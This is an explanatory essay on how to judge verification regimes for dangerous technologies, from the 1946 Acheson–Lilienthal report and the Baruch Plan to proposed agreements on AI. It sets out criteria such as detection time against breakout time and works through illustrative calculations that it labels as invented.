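# How to judge a verification regime for a dangerous technology: the criteria and their trade-offs, 1946 to 2026

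## What a verification regime has to achieve

A verification regime is the set of arrangements states use to check that others are keeping an agreement to limit a dangerous technology. States have made such agreements about nuclear tests, long-range missiles, missile defences, chemical weapons and the civilian use of nuclear material, and since 2023 researchers have proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). The parties are often rivals. Each gives something up because the others promise to give it up too, and each wants to know whether the others are keeping that promise, early enough to respond if they are not.

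Regimes vary widely in how they check compliance. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and its parties relied only on their own satellites and sensors for evidence. START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, had a 74-page inspection protocol. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth in verification and notes that, as of April 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms had expired and nothing had replaced it. Anyone designing a new regime has plenty of precedents but needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad, and the number of inspectors is a poor guide.

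### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, distinguishes three jobs that everyday use groups together as "verification". Monitoring is the gathering of data about an obligation. Verification is governments' political judgement on whether a party is keeping that obligation. Enforcement consists of the incentives and sanctions that make keeping it worthwhile. A regime can do well at one of these and badly at another. Good satellite photographs are of little help if governments cannot agree on what they show, and agreement alone does not stop a violator. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and a London centre for verification research (VERTIC), states that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement.

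A state can monitor another country without its consent by using national technical means, which are the state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence anyway. Inspections require consent because they put people inside another country's sites. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, distinguishes three types: baseline inspections, which establish an inventory at the start; routine inspections, which follow a schedule; and challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

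This evidence means little unless it can be compared with a treaty's text. Woolf treats the treaty's language as the core of a regime because it tells analysts what to look for. Analysts sort and compare the data, political leaders decide whether they amount to a violation, and the government then chooses whether to ask for an explanation or do something stronger. The treaty's wording can make all of this easier or harder. A single missile is proof of a violation under a complete ban, but checking a ceiling of several hundred requires counting them. UNIDIR and VERTIC give this as one reason the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles.

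### What inspection can and cannot show

An inspector at a declared site can count missiles, measure nuclear material, take samples, check a seal or a camera, and compare the results with the host's declaration. If they disagree, the inspector has concrete evidence of a discrepancy. Even then, Ifft writes, inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" and leave governments to decide whether it is a "violation". This makes inspections less confrontational, and the decision may require evidence that the team has never seen.

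An inspection that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds a violation. The forbidden work may be going on at a site nobody visited, or the team may have come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. Ifft therefore argues that an international body may know enough to say that a state is breaking its obligations, but should be careful about certifying that a state is keeping them. He also warns against taking this caution too far, because then no accusation would ever be settled. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that a violator may welcome inspectors so that it can claim to have been cleared.

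Intentions are even harder to verify. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons, so an inspector who confirms that capability learns almost nothing about how the government intends to use it. Negotiators can partly get around this problem by choosing which act to forbid. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for them; according to Ifft, clear evidence of preparations is not even a legitimate reason to request an inspection. This choice keeps arguments about purpose out of the treaty, but it also means that a violator doesn't break the treaty until it has little left to do.

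### The criteria

Most of the criteria for judging a regime go back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American study on controlling atomic energy. The report warned that inspection added to otherwise uncontrolled national programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard" (quoted in Mayhew et al.).

A verification regime should be judged on both how likely it is to detect a violation and how quickly, because certain detection after three years is useless against a violator who needs only one. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, uses both measures, as well as the probability of a false alarm. Detection time runs from the first forbidden step until other states are confident that it has happened.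 Breakout time runs from the same step until the violator reaches a capability that changes the balance of power. Response time is how long other states need after detection to choose a countermeasure and make it take effect. Their ability to disrupt is how much they can achieve in that time, by means ranging from sanctions to sabotage and force, and it matters because a prompt response has no value if it changes nothing.

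Other criteria concern whether states will enter a regime and stay in it. One is great-power position, which is what a leading state gains or loses while the regime holds and where it stands if the regime collapses. Access to information is part of that position. Ifft recalls that some countries complained during the test-ban negotiations that American satellites and sensors gave the United States an unfair advantage. Another criterion is the transition path, which is the order of steps from the present to the full regime and each party's exposure at every step. A baseline inspection, for example, comes early and reveals a great deal, and a state that opens its sites before its rival does cannot take the information back.

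Intrusiveness is how much the inspected side has to put up with. UNIDIR and VERTIC explain that access is usually reciprocal, so each party would like to inspect the others as closely as possible but can have only as much access as it will accept in return. Some treaties ease this problem, without removing it, through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with the agreement. Woolf reports that when the US Senate debated the New START treaty in 2010, some critics doubted that its monitoring would yield enough information about Russia, while others feared that it would give Russia too much about the United States.

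The last criterion is adaptability to new techniques. Weapons technology keeps advancing, and so does dual-use technology, whose civilian and military uses share the same materials or equipment. Monitoring that does not keep up loses its value, even if every party still follows the treaty's procedures.

These criteria have no common unit. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group that includes states with and without nuclear weapons, has its own list, which includes effectiveness, cost-efficiency, non-interference and the protection of weapons knowledge. Bonin and colleagues reproduce the list and note that verification research still lacks agreed measures for comparing methods. The United Nations Disarmament Commission agreed on 16 principles of verification in 1988, but UNIDIR and VERTIC say nobody can fully apply all of them at once because some contradict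 each other.

### The timing condition

Three of the criteria do fit into one inequality, and a regime that fails it gives little protection however well it does on the rest:

detection time + response time < breakout time

American governments have long used a version of this. In Woolf's summary, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. "Militarily significant" means large enough to alter the outcome of a conflict or the balance between the parties. The qualification matters because states often break treaties in small ways. Ifft distinguishes three kinds of violation: late paperwork and honest mistakes, violations that cause political uproar but change little, and violations that could upset a strategic balance.

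Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe a violation that mattered for political reasons. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, so the radar's location broke the treaty. The radar was unsuitable for directing missile defences, so the United States needed no countermeasure. It pursued the case anyway, which Podvig and Woolf find understandable because the radar raised doubts about Soviet compliance elsewhere.

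An example with invented numbers makes the timing condition concrete. Suppose that breakout takes 12 months and that other states need 4 months to respond. Detection must then come within 8 months. Suppose also that monitoring has a 15% chance of exposing the violation in any given month. The chance of missing it eight months running is 0.85 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 27%, so the chance of detection in time is

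1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 73%.

Although the average time to detection is a little under seven months, more than a quarter of violations remain undetected after the eight-month limit. The calculation is also optimistic, because it treats each month as an independent chance of detection. Inspectors who do not know that a site exists will probably miss it in the eighth month for the same reason as in the first.

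Suppose a new technique cuts breakout time to 6 months, while the treaty, the inspectors and the 15% monthly chance of detection stay the same. Only 2 months then remain for detection, and the chance of detection in that time falls to 1 − 0.85^2, or about 28%. To restore it to 73%, the monthly chance would have to rise to about 48%, more than three times as high as before. The table shows these cases and some variations.

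| Breakout time (months) | Response time (months) | Months left for detection | Monthly chance of detection | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 15% | 73% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 20% | 83% |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 15% | 86% |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 15% | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 15% | 28% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 48% | 73% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 15% | 62% |

Better detection, slower breakout and faster response all help, within limits. If breakout takes 6 months, even an instantaneous response leaves a 62% chance of stopping the violator in time. If breakout and response each take 4 months, monitoring helps only if it catches the violator at the first step.

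Each improvement also has drawbacks. Better detection costs more money and reduces privacy, and the returns diminish. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections do well enough for much less money. More sensitive monitoring can also raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 5% a month, to take an invented figure, a state that is keeping the agreement would have about a 46% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. Its accusers would then either act on a mistake or take time to confirm the alarm, which lengthens the detection time that the extra sensitivity was meant to shorten.

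Slowing breakout usually means limiting the materials or equipment states may hold, which keeps them further from the dangerous capability. If the technology is dual-use, they also give up civilian benefits. To respond faster, governments have to decide in advance what they will do, and perhaps keep the means ready. But this readiness can also shorten a state's own breakout time, and its rivals have to plan for that. The United States, for example, wanted the test ban to leave preparations for a nuclear test legal, partly so that states could withdraw and act quickly if they had to.

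### Why the chance of being caught deters

A regime may also work by deterring a state from cheating. UNIDIR and VERTIC stress that deterrence does not require certain detection, because a violator cannot be sure of escaping notice even under fairly weak monitoring. But Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the unfavourable consequences to outweigh its gains. "Detecting violations is not enough," he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961; what counted were the political and military consequences (reprinted in *The Foreign Service Journal*, 2009). Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still regarded what happens after detection as the fundamental question of compliance.

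Simple algebra captures the argument. Let C be what a state gets from complying, T what it gets from a successful breakout, and R what it gets if the others catch it in time, with T the largest and R the smallest. If q is the chance that they do catch it in time, cheating brings q × R + (1 − q) × T on average. Cheating stops being attractive once q reaches

(T − C) / (T − R).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development. In its model, the time left to answer a secret advance is the rival's catch-up time minus the delay in restarting one's own work. With illustrative values of 2.5 for C, 3.2 for T and 1.0 for R, the threshold is about 32%, so the 73% in the invented example above would deter and the 28% would not. The threshold is very sensitive to enforcement, which illustrates Iklé's point that without consequences, even near-perfect detection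 leaves a reason to cheat. If weak sanctions raise R from 1.0 to 2.0, the threshold rises to 58%. It reaches 100% if a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than one who complied.

Deterrence is still a lower standard than security. At Gan's threshold, a state that tries to break out anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Some states may try, because they value success more than outsiders suppose or, as UNIDIR and VERTIC put it, do not care about getting caught. To hold such a violator's chance of success to one in five, a government needs a monthly detection chance of about 18% if it has 8 months to detect the violation, and about 55% if it has 2. Beyond monitoring, UNIDIR and VERTIC want warning of preparations before a violation, and they want states to keep enforcement measures, mutual assistance and other means of defence in place in case deterrence fails.

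## 1946: Why the Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected inspection as the main safeguard

In January 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the United Nations was about to create a commission on the control of atomic energy. The American delegate would need a proposal, so James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee of five on 7 January, with his deputy Dean Acheson as chairman. The committee recruited a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility. The board also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it developed the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

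The consultants spent about seven weeks visiting plants, questioning scientists and drafting. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was offered as "a place to begin" rather than a final plan. The State Department published it for discussion without adopting it as policy.

The consultants started from a declaration that the American, British and Canadian leaders had issued in November 1945. It called for international control because atomic weapons were uniquely destructive, no adequate defence existed, and no nation could keep a monopoly of them. The consultants thought the end of the American monopoly would be especially bad for the United States, because a country reluctant to strike first is at a disadvantage against surprise attack.

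Like most people who had studied the problem, the consultants first tried to make inspection work. Nations would promise not to build bombs, continue to develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and admit international inspectors to check that they kept the promise. The consultants unanimously abandoned this approach. They still considered inspection a vital part of any plan, but thought it could work only if other measures first made the inspectors' job much smaller.

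### The case against relying on inspection

Atomic bombs need either uranium-235 or plutonium. Large plants have to separate uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the common form. Reactors produce plutonium, and chemical plants then extract it from the used uranium. A civilian power programme needs the same mines and refineries and may need the same reactors. An inspector at a lawful reactor would therefore have to judge what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspectors would have to cover every stage from ore to weapon, on every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

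The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. An inspector cannot look for a process based on a principle he doesn't know, and a government planning to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating easier. The consultants thought an agency with no research of its own would soon fall behind.

The consultants doubted that an inspection agency could hire the right people. They thought good physicists and engineers wanted to build things, while this job consisted of auditing accounts and looking for bad faith. It offered, in their words, "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Later experience only partly bears out this prediction. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that the IAEA's inspectors were by then professionals who specialised in inspection. The IAEA had found people to do the work,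 but they were not the researcher-inspectors the consultants had wanted.

Inspection would require many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for one nationally run diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, but gave no breakdown of the figure. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. Companies would fear for their trade secrets. Sooner or later a government would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it. The consultants expected Americans to dislike all this as much as anyone else would.

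The consultants' last argument was that even a nation that had sincerely renounced the bomb might start a secret programme because it feared a rival would cheat. If every nation is allowed to run reactors that could quickly be turned to bomb-making, each will wonder what the others are doing and build up some capacity in reserve. More or better inspectors would not remove that incentive.

According to Wu, two of the consultants' sponsors on Acheson's committee objected that the draft played down the need for inspection. They were the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme. Conant considered inspectors' freedom of access vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the tone on inspection stayed negative.

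### The six criteria

Having rejected inspection as the main safeguard, the consultants listed what any adequate plan would have to do. The Acheson–Lilienthal report has six criteria, which amount to the following:

1. **Manageable enforcement.** The plan must reduce the job of enforcing the ban to a size that an organisation can handle. A plan that depends on watching the whole of a nation's industry fails this test.
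2. **Clear and early warning.** Steps towards atomic war must produce reliable danger signals that leave other nations time to act, alone or together.
3. **Safety if the plan fails.** The plan must provide security while it works. If it collapses, a nation such as the United States must still be relatively secure compared with any other.
4. **A constructive purpose.** The plan must promote research and the useful applications of atomic energy as well as forbid weapons. The consultants did not believe that a purely police-like plan could be effective.
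5. **Flexibility.** The organisation must be able to take on new dangers as the science changes, and to extend or reduce its controls.
6. **Less rivalry.** The plan must rest on international action and keep nations from competing in the dangerous parts of the field.

The requirement of clear and early warning resembles the timing condition, but adds that the signal should be unambiguous. An ambiguous signal would delay the response, because governments that are still arguing about what they have seen will not act together. The consultants set no minimum chance of detection and did not specify what "appropriate action" would be.

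The criteria also conflict with one another. Promoting atomic energy means building more reactors, which makes enforcement harder. A flexible boundary between permitted and forbidden work can keep up with science, but violations are clearest when the boundary is fixed.

### Making the mine itself the violation

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed to change what counted as a violation. It first divided activities into "dangerous" and "safe". An activity was dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. The report classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives as dangerous. It classed radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors as safe, along with, though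 with less certainty, power reactors that ran on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

Next, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed giving every dangerous activity to a new international body under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, which would run its own mines, refineries, reactors, separation plants and laboratories. Nations and companies would keep the safe activities. The Authority would license their reactors and lease them the fuel, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right to visit.

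Once the Authority was the only lawful operator, a national uranium mine would break the agreement as soon as it opened. The Acheson–Lilienthal report called this a "red light", meaning that other nations would not have to wait for evidence that anyone planned to misuse the ore. The same applied to a national plutonium reactor, whatever its stated purpose. Nobody had to prove a purpose in the later case of the Krasnoyarsk radar either.

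Banning national reactors makes the discovery of one much stronger evidence that its owner is planning a bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one state in ten is planning a bomb, that all of these states build a plutonium-producing reactor, and that eight in ten of the other states build one too, for electricity. Discovering a reactor then raises the chance that its owner is planning a bomb from 10% to about 12%. If national reactors are illegal, and only one in a hundred of the other states appears to have one, by mistake, the same discovery raises the chance to about 92%. This difference depends on states that don't want a bomb obeying the rules. A state that illegally mined uranium for profit, or out of resentment of the Authority, would raise the same suspicion without wanting a bomb.

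The signal would also come earlier, because under the Authority a government would commit a violation as soon as it opened its own mine. Under inspection alone, a violation might begin only when the government diverted plutonium from a lawful reactor, by which time it would have done most of the work toward a bomb.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report kept some inspection, but planned it on a large, systematic scale only for raw materials, mostly as a continuing geological survey. Engineers from the Authority would visit licensed power reactors often, both to check them and to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government for access. The Authority could also make its own work easier to check, for instance by not mining ore deposits whose output would be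 hard to audit.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that the Authority do research and run plants partly to solve the problems of knowledge and recruitment. Staff working at the forefront of the field would be more likely to recognise a new route to a bomb, and the jobs would appeal to able scientists.

### Protection against seizure and collapse

The plan created a new danger, because a nation could seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to stop a seizure by force, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host's army. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied instead on a "strategic balance" in which the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs.

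In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. Distributing plants among countries would have given them something better to rely on. It would also have ended the American advantage, a large concession by the United States.

To make seizure less useful, the Authority would choose the least dangerous plant designs and keep its stocks small and, where possible, unsuitable for bombs. Under these conditions, the consultants estimated that after a seizure a nation would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. Everyone would notice the seizure at once, so other nations would have nearly the whole year to respond.

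It was less certain how states would use the year of warning. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, points out that the plan relied heavily on states being willing to go to war. The most threatened states could take over the Authority's plants in their own region and arm themselves. This protected countries with a plant nearby better than those without one, and the consultants offered their reassurance only to "the major powers". Balancing the plants among countries also brought more of them within about a year of having the bomb, which the consultants accepted because those countries would at least be equally close to it.

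### How reliable was the year of warning?

The consultants claimed only that their scheme had a reasonable prospect of staying valid for the next decade or two. Even over that period, the warning time depended on three technical assumptions.

Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another form of the same element that spoils it as an explosive. The two forms behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Denaturing allowed the consultants to leave power reactors in national hands. They estimated that a nation that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Time magazine thought the effectiveness of the whole plan depended on denaturing.

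The public discussion soon made officials uneasy, and Groves called together scientists from the bomb programme. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that the State Department published in a press release on 9 April 1946. They wrote that denaturing was helpful, but that a system of control based solely on it would not be safe. In some cases, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. A nation would need separation plants to reverse it, and would probably take one to three years to build and use them. If the plants already existed, the delay would be only months. The scientists therefore thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

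Denatured fuel gives a long warning only if other nations already know that its holder has no secret separation plant. Finding such a plant is one of the hardest tasks in monitoring, which weakens the argument that little inspection is needed.

Denaturing also worked less well for plutonium than for uranium. Uranium with a low share of uranium-235 cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. But according to Nuclear Policy 101, the forms of plutonium meant to spoil the explosive mainly caused problems for designs as primitive as the Nagasaki bomb, and tests in the late 1940s showed that newer designs could overcome them. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium that a state can use in weapons. Wu wrote in 1972 that, after 25 years, no one had shown that denaturing worked in practice.

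The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Route to atomic weapons | Estimated time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the Authority's plants | A year or more, for enough weapons to influence a war | Acheson–Lilienthal report |
| Divert denatured fuel from one power reactor | Two or three years, for a small number of weapons | Acheson–Lilienthal report |
| Build separation plants and treat denatured material | One to three years, for a significant number | State Department |
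| Treat denatured material in plants that already exist | Some months, before significant production | State Department |
| Put bomb-ready material into a device | Days or hours | Nuclear Policy 101 |

In the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants accepted that uranium was fairly widespread, but they also assumed, on expert advice, that rich deposits formed only under very special geological conditions. The Authority would therefore have a limited area to survey and control. A mining engineer who advised Bernard Baruch, the financier chosen to present the American plan to the United Nations, doubted that it would be so easy. Wu reports that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. Each discovery would have given the Authority more land to watch. The plan allowed for this by giving the Authority a permanent right to survey any region again, but using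 that right would have meant sending more foreign geologists to more places.

The remaining assumption was that the plants would stay large. The consultants admitted that a violator might hide one operation through camouflage or a remote location, but thought an entire programme, from the mine to a militarily important number of bombs, was too vast to hide. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants expected this to remain true but warned that it was "not a law of nature". A small plant with an ordinary electricity supply would have left inspectors without some of the best evidence of a secret programme. The consultants wanted the Authority's own researchers to discover such improvements first so that it would know what to look for, though this would not have made a small plant easier to find.

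### The price in sovereignty

A government that joined the plan would have given up the right to mine or enrich its own uranium, run plutonium-producing reactors and study atomic explosives, and would have had to admit the Authority's geologists indefinitely. The Authority would have chosen sites for its large reactors mainly to keep the strategic balance, although the reactors would also have produced electricity. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel, so around half of all atomic power would have remained an international monopoly.

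The consultants knew they were asking a lot. They rejected a complete monopoly because it would be hard to live under and would cause, to a lesser degree, the irritation and deceit they expected from mass inspection. Their plan reduced the intrusion of policing national factories by removing the most sensitive factories from national control.

Whether the warning justified the loss of sovereignty depends partly on how much a surprise attack could achieve. The consultants assumed that no adequate defence was possible. Nuclear Policy 101 considers the threat exaggerated and cites the economist Jacob Viner, who questioned in 1945 whether an atomic aggressor would always win. A country whose forces could survive an attack and strike back might deter it, and could accept a shorter warning. The present nuclear regime requires states to give up much less sovereignty. They may enrich uranium and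 separate plutonium themselves, under inspection, an arrangement the consultants thought could not provide security.

Resistance to international ownership of mines began inside the American government, before the plan reached the United Nations. Wu writes that mining executives told Baruch international management would upset wages and prove unworkable. John Hancock, one of Baruch's advisers, argued that countries where uranium was a by-product of important mines would never accept international ownership, and he preferred more inspection. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Baruch's team settled on giving the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word that allowed nations to keep their mines under its control. This made the plan easier for mine owners to accept, but if some national mines were lawful, finding one would no longer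 prove a violation, and someone would again have to check where the ore was going.

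## 1946–1949: The Baruch Plan, the Soviet reply and the order of steps

The United States had all the large plants and all the bombs, so putting the Authority in charge of every dangerous plant required a transition. In their first draft, the consultants wrote little about this beyond proposing that the Authority begin with a survey of raw materials. According to Wu, Acheson's committee made them add a chapter on the transition, which they did unhappily because they thought a schedule would imply distrust of other nations.

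The committee's reasons were largely military. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime scientific research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the United States gave up its bombs in a single step, it would become the weaker power. Groves wanted explicit stages so that Americans could see where they would stand if another country double-crossed them.

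### The consultants' chapter on transition

In the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants separated the steps that had to come in a certain order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come first because everything else the Authority did depended on it, and the Authority also needed to start its own research early. The remaining steps included the transfer of the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the stocks of bombs and bomb material. The consultants thought the timing of these steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, and they left the timing to negotiators. Acheson added in his covering letter that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some later stage, not as soon as the Authority began work.

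The consultants concluded that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would be "in a favorable position" throughout the transition, since it would still have at least as many atomic facilities on its soil as the finished plan allowed it. Knowledge was harder to protect, because the United Nations commission could not discuss control without some theoretical information that was still secret. A hostile government could use that information to rule out unworkable designs and work on several problems at once. The consultants thought this might save a rival nothing, or perhaps "a year or so", but they could not be more exact without knowing how far the rival had got. Practical manufacturing knowledge would stay secret until the Authority needed it for a particular job, and weapons research could come last.

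### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous work, but added penalties for violations. He listed five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to deliberately interfering with the Authority, and called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations.

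Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He argued that a long debate in the Security Council would use up this warning time. He was trying to shorten the response time in the timing condition. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed penalties. They accepted that their plan was only a warning device, but they considered absolute security unattainable and penalties unworkable in the politics of the time.

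Removing the veto would probably not have made the response to a violation much faster. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that once a nation had broken the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about later technologies, agree that the veto had little strategic importance. An American memorandum to the Commission described another legal route, in which the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one, so that the Charter's right of self-defence would apply. But removing the veto was politically difficult. The United States had itself insisted on a veto when the Charter was drafted, because it did not want other countries to order American troops into action.

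Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when control was operating effectively and the penalties were in place. He wanted the charter to set out the stages, but he offered no dates. President Truman wrote to him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite order, disarmament before verification. He proposed a convention under which all parties would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their existing stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, adds that each country would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. Each government would thus have been responsible for punishing breaches on its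 own territory, including any it had ordered. One committee would then work out how to exchange scientific information and another how to ensure compliance, while the Security Council's veto would remain.

The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), told the Secretary of State by telegram that the proposal was "disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue, inspection. In the summer, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), a report in the Papers Past newspaper archive. Lilienthal's consultants had also doubted inspection and turned to international ownership instead, but Gromyko concluded that states must rely on cooperation and on keeping their treaties.

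The Soviet position on inspection did change. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a cable of 7 November 1946 in which Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested to Stalin that they add an international control body, created through the Security Council, to their disarmament proposals. In 1947 the Soviet delegation offered periodic inspections of declared facilities but would not accept inspectors stationed permanently in a country. Most of the Commission thought the offer barely covered secret plants. It would have helped inspectors check a government's accounts but done little to help them find a mine or reactor missing from those accounts.

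### Who is exposed at each step

The table compares the American order of steps with the original Soviet one. For each step, it shows which power would suffer most if the agreement collapsed or the other side cheated at that point, assuming that each step takes place as proposed.

| Step | American order | Most exposed | Soviet order | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States discloses theoretical information | United States: a rival may save a year or so | States ban the production and use of atomic weapons | United States: it stops production but cannot check whether others start |
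| 2 | The Authority surveys uranium everywhere and takes control of it | Soviet Union: it reveals its resources while the United States still has bombs | States destroy their weapons within three months | United States: it loses its arsenal and faces a larger army |
| 3 | The Authority takes over plants and builds others abroad | Both: the Soviet Union has no bomb, and the United States is sharing practical knowledge | Committees work out a system of control | United States: it has disarmed, and the committees may not agree |
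| 4 | The United States gives up its bombs | United States: it relies on the Authority to find any secret bomb | Control begins, subject to the veto | All states: a permanent member can block penalties against itself |

Each government proposed that the other take the first large risk. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory years before it knew whether the United States would disarm. The Soviet order would have had the United States disarm within months, with no assurance that a second agreement, on control, would follow. Wu notes that the Soviet side recognised it could not guarantee that agreement.

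Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey of Soviet resources as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away afterwards having given up little. Wallace made a similar complaint in 1946, saying that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the Baruch Plan required it to give up both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a feature of Baruch's version, but the consultants had already put raw materials first for technical reasons. The consultants' distinction between a workable order and an acceptable one failed at the first major step, which the Authority most needed to take early but which required the Soviet Union to give up the most.

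A survey would also have shown an attacker where to strike. Some prominent Americans advocated force, among them the military analyst George Eliot, who proposed in 1949 that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find little public support for such a war in the late 1940s, but a Soviet planner could not assume that this would last.

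### Why protection looked like a permanent disadvantage

The consultants wanted the United States to have relative security if the plan collapsed. That meant being ahead of the Soviet Union, so the two rivals could not both have it.

If the Soviet Union honestly suspended its bomb programme and the plan then collapsed, its first bomb would be delayed by the length of the suspension minus any time saved through American disclosures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is four years from a bomb when the treaty begins, the plan collapses three years later, and the disclosures have saved it a year of work. It then needs three more years and gets its bomb in year six instead of year four. The slower the transition, the more the Soviet Union loses if the plan fails, while the United States keeps its bombs and may have made more.

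The American fear can be understood from the same numbers. If the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme, the disclosures would bring its bomb forward to year three. If the transition had reached its last step by then, the United States would have no bombs just as the Soviet Union acquired one.

The length of the Soviet disadvantage also depended on who decided when a stage was over. The Commission's majority proposed that the Commission should decide. Most of its members supported the American plan, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any close vote. Before atomic weapons were eliminated, the majority required the safeguards then operating to "clearly signify to the world" that they made every state secure. This is a political judgement, and an unwilling majority could have said for years that the test had not been met. Even after the last step, American scientists and engineers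 would still have known how to make bombs.

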